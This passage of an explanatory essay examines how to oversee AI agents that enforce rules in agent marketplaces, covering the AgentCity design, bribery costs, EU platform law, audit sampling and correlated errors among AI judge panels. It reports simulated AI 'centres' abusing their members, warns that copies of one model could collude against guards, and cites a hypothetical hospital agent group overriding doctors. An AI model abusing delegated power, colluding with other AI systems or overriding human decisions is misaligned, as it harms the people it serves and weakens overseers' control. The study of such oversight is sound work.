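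Still, the expectation was reasonable under these rules. An agent that had left a centre had a 50% chance of regaining the option to rejoin before each later choice of group. Agents could not see how a centre had treated others, so newcomers had no warning. If a replacement arrives after five rounds, the loss to the centre of a seven-member group falls from 2.26 to 0.11, below the 1.96 it gains. On these numbers, abuse would then leave the centre better off in every group of three or more.

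Leaving would therefore be a stronger threat if the members who left could warn others. But traders can falsely accuse an enforcer as easily as they can accuse a competitor, so someone other than the enforcer has to decide which complaints are true.

### Separating rules, enforcement and judgment

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose dividing power over an AI agent economy so that agents write the rules for each task, software applies them, and people judge disputes and order sanctions. The rules are smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a shared public ledger and that anyone can read.

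A proposed rule needs five agents to sponsor it and a vote with at least 60% turnout. The system checks the proposal against a constitution that only people can change. A "clerk" agent then turns the approved proposal into code from a template, and a final check confirms that the code matches what the agents approved. An agent that carries out a task must submit a digital fingerprint of its work log before anyone evaluates the result, so it cannot rewrite the log. If the agent's behaviour looks abnormal, the software freezes it and refers the case to a human panel, and any penalty falls on the agent's owner.

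The design also restrains the judges. The panel needs at least five members, and no judge may rule on a case involving an agent they are associated with. Each judge posts a stake, which the panel can take away by a two-thirds vote. Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing enough judges would cost 67–80% of the value of the project in dispute, and call this economically irrational.

That conclusion doesn't follow if a briber can capture most of the project's value. With seven judges and a $1 million project, each judge stakes about $143,000, so bribing five costs about $714,000. A briber who could take the whole million would still gain $286,000. The five bribed judges would also control the vote on whether they lose their stakes, so they might accept much less. The design's watchdog mechanism would then have to catch them.

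The powers are not fully separate either, because the human panel can both amend the constitution and judge cases under it. The design also assumes that the clerk agents, which register members, run debates and turn votes into code, are honest. Forfeited stakes go into a treasury that helps pay for governance. By the proposal's own figures, the treasury takes in $51,000 a month and pays out $98,700. Ruan and Zhang expect people to close this gap by adjusting the settings, but one way to do that is to penalize more owners.

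Ruan and Zhang had run only small pilots, with five agents and mock contracts, when they published the design in April 2026. Their main experiment, still in progress, compares four levels of governance among 200 agents. It cannot show whether human judges would abuse their power, because a program with fixed decision rules replaces them.

Ruan's *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (March 2026) proposes a similar three-way division and treats the public ledger as a fourth branch, comparable to an auditor-general or an ombudsman. Anyone could use the ledger to check whether the enforcers had followed the rules. Ruan argues that this requires a blockchain only when strangers' agents trade across the internet and no operator has everyone's trust. Within one company, an ordinary database would do.

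A ledger can prove that an enforcer imposed a fine, but not that the evidence was sound, and it has no record of offences the enforcer ignored. The March paper illustrates its design with a hypothetical cross-border financial settlement. Both proposals come from the NetX Foundation, and the March design would run on NetX's own blockchain, so tests by outsiders would be especially useful.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested a simpler separation with working agents. In their market program, one component requests penalties and another checks them against the published rules. The second component rejected 244 requests to suspend a firm because the signs of collusion had not lasted long enough. The rules also have a digital fingerprint, so an auditor can detect whether the operator has quietly changed them.

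Fixed code can therefore restrain an overeager enforcer. But the researchers wrote the rules and controlled both the code and the enforcer, and nobody in the experiment tried to bribe or alter either one. In a real market, whoever could change the published rules would hold much of the power.

### Reasons, records and appeals

Human traders already have some protection when a platform suspends them. The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 covers marketplaces where businesses sell to consumers. A marketplace that suspends a seller must give its reasons, including the specific facts behind them, by the time the suspension takes effect. If it closes the account, it must normally explain why 30 days in advance. Larger marketplaces must also run a free complaints system and name outside mediators.

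The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 adds duties for platforms that host what their users post, including product listings. A platform that restricts a user for posting something illegal or against its terms must explain the decision and disclose any use of automation. All but the smallest platforms must accept complaints for at least six months after a decision and may not resolve them by automated means alone. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, although its decisions don't bind either side. Platforms must send their reasons to a public database, where researchers can look for patterns that no single user could see.

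The act also requires platforms to temporarily stop processing reports, after a warning, from people who frequently submit obviously unfounded ones. This is a cruder version of the reputation scores that Ye and Steinhardt tested.

Some of these protections may disappear, because the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, would repeal the Platform-to-Business Regulation (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, points out that the Digital Markets Act, which governs the largest platforms, relies on definitions in that regulation, so legislators would have to renegotiate that act first. The Digital Services Act would still require platforms to give reasons, but not 30 days' notice.

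People can also use data protection law to find out what data a platform holds about them. *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), a page of the German news site netzpolitik.org, notes that Uber drivers have requested their data to defend their rights as workers. It also reports a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the EU's Omnibus package would weaken employees' data rights. EU governments agreed their position on the data part of the package on 21 October 2026.

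These laws protect the person or firm that holds the account, so they should also help a business when a marketplace suspends its selling agent. But the 2019 regulation does not cover a market where firms' agents sell only to other firms. And if a marketplace does not know who an agent's principal is, it has nobody to send its reasons to.

An appeal also helps less if it comes late. A marketplace can refund a fine but cannot give back the customers an agent lost during a month's suspension. Automatic enforcement would do less damage if it began with short suspensions and longer ones required a hearing.

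Human staff may be unable to review every decision by an enforcer that handles thousands of cases an hour, but an auditor can check a random sample. If 5% of suspensions are unjustified, a sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one. The auditor would also need to sample rejected complaints and ordinary transactions to find offences that the enforcer ignored.

Sampling also has to happen often enough. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act relies on intermittent oversight, which does not give regulators the tools to oversee AI agents or intervene in what they do. Regulators would face the same problem with an enforcer that is itself an AI agent.

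### Are several AI enforcers independent of one another?

An obvious way to handle many appeals is to have a second AI model review the first one's decisions, or to have a panel of models vote. Either method works well only if the models make different mistakes. Researchers measure this by the correlation ρ between the models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always err together. A panel of *n* judges then provides about as much information as

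*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this formula to models that had to pick the better of two answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used questions about whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a panel that checked labels for products in online shops.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
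|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Models from different companies can be poor checks on one another. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, a second model would repeat about 8% of the first one's mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, it would repeat about 60%, so an agent that one model had wrongly convicted would usually lose its appeal to another.

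Agreement among judges can also make a verdict look more certain than it is. In one of Kohli's tests, all nine models gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions. They were wrong on 9.1% of these, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. In two further tests, the best single model matched or beat the whole panel, and more sophisticated ways of counting votes hardly helped.

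The evidence on how to choose a more varied panel is mixed, and a more varied panel is not always more accurate. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so using different families helped. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models' errors were about equally correlated whether the models came from the same company or different ones. The leading models shared few errors with small open models (a correlation of 0.07). Adding five small models to six leading ones made the panel more accurate on both sets of questions, but on one set the three models in the table's first row were more accurate than all eleven (93.3% against 91.5%).

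None of these tasks involved deciding whether a trader had broken a rule, so the correlation could be higher or lower for such decisions. An operator could measure it by giving the proposed judges a set of past cases that people have decided carefully. Hossain and colleagues recommend a similar check with a small set of trusted examples.

Enforcers may share a willingness to abuse their power as well as a tendency to make the same errors. Every centre in the simulations by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran on the same model, Luna. A member who left an abusive centre could only join another run by Luna or do without one, which may partly explain why abuse stayed so common. Luna and Sol did not always behave alike, though. They agreed on whether to start new abuse in 65.7% of situations, compared with about 53% if their choices had been unrelated.

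Copies of one model would also be poorly suited to Hurwicz's loop of guards, which needs at least one guard who refuses to collude. If the copies have similar instructions, an offer that corrupts one may well corrupt them all.

### Where could the chain of oversight end?

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) argues mathematically that the chain of accountability may sometimes lead to no one who can be held responsible. Systems of accountability assume that at least one identifiable party had enough influence over an outcome, and knew enough about it, to bear responsibility. In the paper's model, this assumption cannot hold once agents' autonomy passes a certain threshold. The paper's example is a hospital where a group of agents reallocates ventilators according to its own predictions and overrides the doctors' protocol.

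If the result carries over to enforcement, adding overseers above a highly autonomous enforcer would not restore responsibility, but limiting what the enforcer may do alone might. For example, an AI enforcer could be allowed to freeze an agent for a day, while a named person decides whether to remove the agent and answers for that decision.

Fixed code also needs oversight, because somebody can change it. Ruan and Zhang concede that their design has no defence if the human judges are corrupt and most of the agents are hostile. Courts can provide an outside check by ordering an operator to open its records or compensate a trader, but somebody first has to notice the abuse and bring a case.

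The principals who pay for enforcement are well placed to notice abuse, much as the farmers near Valencia were when they watched their own canals, but each has little reason to monitor the enforcer alone. Suppose an enforcer overcharges 1,000 principals by $10 a year each, and an audit that would stop it costs $2,000. Together they lose $10,000 a year, but no one would spend $2,000 to recover $10. A compulsory levy of $2 each would pay for the audit. The principals would also have to choose the auditor themselves, because an auditor whom the enforcer can dismiss has a reason to overlook abuse. They would have to pay the auditor a fixed fee, since a share of the penalties would be an incentive to invent violations.
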